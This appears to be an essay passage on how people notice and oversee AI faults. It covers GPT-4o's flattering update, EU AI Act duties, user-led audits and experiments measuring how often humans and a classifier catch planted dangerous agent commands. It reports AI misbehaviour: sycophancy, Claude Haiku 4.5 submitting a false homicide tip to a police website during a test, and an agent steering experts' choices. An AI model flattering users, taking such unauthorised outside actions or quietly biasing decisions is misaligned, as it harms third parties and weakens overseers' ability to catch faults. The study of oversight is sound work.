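The same case is also evidence against relying on users, because those in the A/B test had liked the new version. The trial's smaller size may partly explain why its users reacted differently from the public. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a tiny share could produce many complaints, while a small trial is more like the example with 2,000 users. Complaints also let people explain what is bothering them, which the ratings, preferences and usage measured in the trial did not.

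OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to notice for themselves that ChatGPT had changed. Regular users could do this if they had learned what to expect from it, although some of the flattery may have been extreme enough for a newcomer to notice. It helped that the flattery appeared in plain language on many people's screens, that the company was watching for trouble, and that it had an earlier version ready to restore.

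### A false tip that nobody noticed

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during one of Anthropic's tests. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

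Anthropic and the police department both had a record of the tip long before anyone noticed it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records after Anthropic called. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, which prevented harm but also made it unlikely that anyone at the department would ask where it had come from.

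Better mental models might have helped the people who wrote Claude's instructions, but not the police, who didn't know that an AI was involved. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Deployers in an earlier experiment had also expected their prompts to work better than they did.

Anthropic describes this and other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and says they had minimal real-world impact. A harmless incident can still reveal a serious gap in detection, since a more damaging submission might have gone unnoticed for just as long. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it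 confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

### Approving and interrupting an agent

Some agents ask their users for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could let it proceed without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people's use of this option changes with experience.

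The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they switch from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

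Experienced users interrupt more often, which could be a sign of skill but doesn't show that they are more alert. Suppose a new user and an experienced user would each stop 9 steps out of 100. The new user might refuse permission for four and interrupt the other five. The experienced user no longer gets permission requests, so has to interrupt all nine. Their interruption rates would be 5% and 9%, although they are equally watchful.

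The rise in automatic approval could have causes other than complacency. Anthropic notes that some people may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences. Users who don't trust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would leave mostly satisfied users in the experienced group.

Approval rates are also weak evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of requests, and warns that people who have to approve so many stop paying close attention. That is plausible, but an attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

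A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% if they had already answered at least 50 requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, caught 89%.

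Paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature of its own product. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people for constant approval, but notes that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

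These results make automatic approval look less like complacency, since people who choose it are giving up a check that caught only about one dangerous command in seven. Researchers don't know whether these users catch more by watching and interrupting, but could find out by planting the same commands in the sessions of new and experienced users who had turned on automatic approval. Watching is also becoming harder. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that the longest stretches of work without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months.

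Knowing the subject helps people work with an agent. Anthropic found that experts in the task's field succeeded more often with Claude Code and recovered from errors more easily, while programming skill didn't bring the same advantage. This is consistent with people needing to know what a good result looks like to judge whether something is a fault.

But experts also defer to agents when there is more than one reasonable answer. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which had a randomly assigned preference for one of the options. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, they would have chosen it about half the time, whatever their own views. An agent with a consistent bias could influence thousands of such decisions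 without doing anything a user would report, because accepting a reasonable suggestion isn't a mistake.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some informal oversight a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to override or stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

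Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

The two articles therefore address every step from misbehavior to correction. Detecting "unexpected" performance is the step that depends most on prediction, but neither article sets a standard for how accurately overseers must predict a system or requires anyone to test them. A company could train its staff well on a system's limits and still learn little about whether they would notice a fault. On Volvo's test track, training made little visible difference to how many drivers crashed.

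These rules don't cover most people who chat with an AI, because the Act doesn't count people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, and an ordinary chatbot conversation is not usually a high-risk use. The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

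### One overseer and many users

Ben Green (2022) argues against relying on rules like these in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from earlier research that people can't do what the policies expect. Such policies can also do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

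Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. The experiment with planted commands shows why that evidence matters, since a rule that a person must approve every action would have sounded reassuring in a proposal. Oversight can still work in some cases. People who knew which two woodpeckers an AI confused could correct its mistakes.

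Green's argument is mainly about officials who each review an algorithm's advice on individual cases, while research on user-led auditing considers what large numbers of users can find together. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and colleagues argue that users, regardless of how much they know about the algorithm, can find harmful behavior that formal audits miss.

In September 2020, users noticed that Twitter's software for cropping photo previews seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. They tested this by posting long images with a white person at one end and a Black person at the other. Twitter had checked the software for racial bias before releasing it and found none. When the company looked again, it found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favor of white people, and in 2021 it began showing most photos on phones without cropping them.

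The users expected the software to treat people equally, and they could test that by changing who was in the picture, without knowing how it chose what to show. The difference Twitter measured was smaller than the most striking examples suggested, so users were better at finding the problem than at estimating its size.

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos and colleagues used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how users look for harmful behavior in algorithms. Users' own experiences of bias in society strongly influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted the results. Discussing their findings with others also helped them. A varied group of users may therefore notice more problems than a small team of experts, who can test only for those they think of.

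In *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for exploring a system that rates how toxic comments are. The participants found problems that earlier formal audits had identified and others that had received little attention. For example, the system was too lenient on veiled forms of hate and too strict on slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted.

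It is possible for most individuals to miss a fault while the group finds it. If each person has a 13.6% chance of catching a fault, like the testers who saw a dangerous command, the chance that at least one of ten people catches it is

1 − (1 − 0.136)^10 = 77%

This assumes that their chances are independent. If everyone shares a misconception, such as expecting an AI to struggle with the same things people do, ten people may do little better than one. It also assumes that all ten encounter the same fault and that a late discovery is still useful. Both were true of Twitter's previews and GPT-4o's flattery, but a dangerous command appears on one person's screen and may do damage immediately.

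Case studies of user-led audits start with faults that users found, so they can't show how many faults users missed. Users can also raise false alarms, so somebody still has to investigate their reports. In the feed experiment, for example, some people thought an algorithm favored popular posts when it ignored popularity.

### Helping people notice

Developers and deployers could test people's predictions before they release a system. For example, a deployer could write down how they expect a chatbot to respond to 40 messages before sending them, including some from users who are mistaken or about to do something unwise. Wrong predictions would show where the system prompt doesn't do what its writer thinks it does. If OpenAI's expert testers had predicted the updated GPT-4o's replies and found them consistently more flattering than expected, they might have been able to give the company something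 more specific than a feeling that the model was off.

A better test for people who approve an agent's actions is to plant harmful requests occasionally. The tester should count both the harmful requests these people catch and the harmless ones they refuse, because someone who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Showing people known failures also helps, as it did for drivers in a simulator, because users may never encounter those failures in ordinary use. But it can't prepare them for failures that nobody has discovered yet.

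Companies should also announce updates, because people, like Marvin's users, base their expectations on the old version. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to describe their known limitations. An announcement would be most useful if it showed the old and new answers to the same questions, since users can't tell what to expect from a phrase like "improved personality". People may imagine changes after reading about them, so companies would have to check the complaints that follow.

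Finally, companies could pool users' reports instead of treating each one as a separate complaint. A report is much easier to check if it includes the exact request, the date and the model version, so that other people can try to reproduce the problem. Checking matters because users can believe one another's false claims about a system. The company also needs to give someone the authority to delay or withdraw an update in response to these reports.

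A reporting system should be open to people who aren't users, such as the Philadelphia police. They would also need to know that an AI had contacted them and where to report it. An agent that fills in forms on other organizations' websites could give its developer's name and a contact address with each submission.
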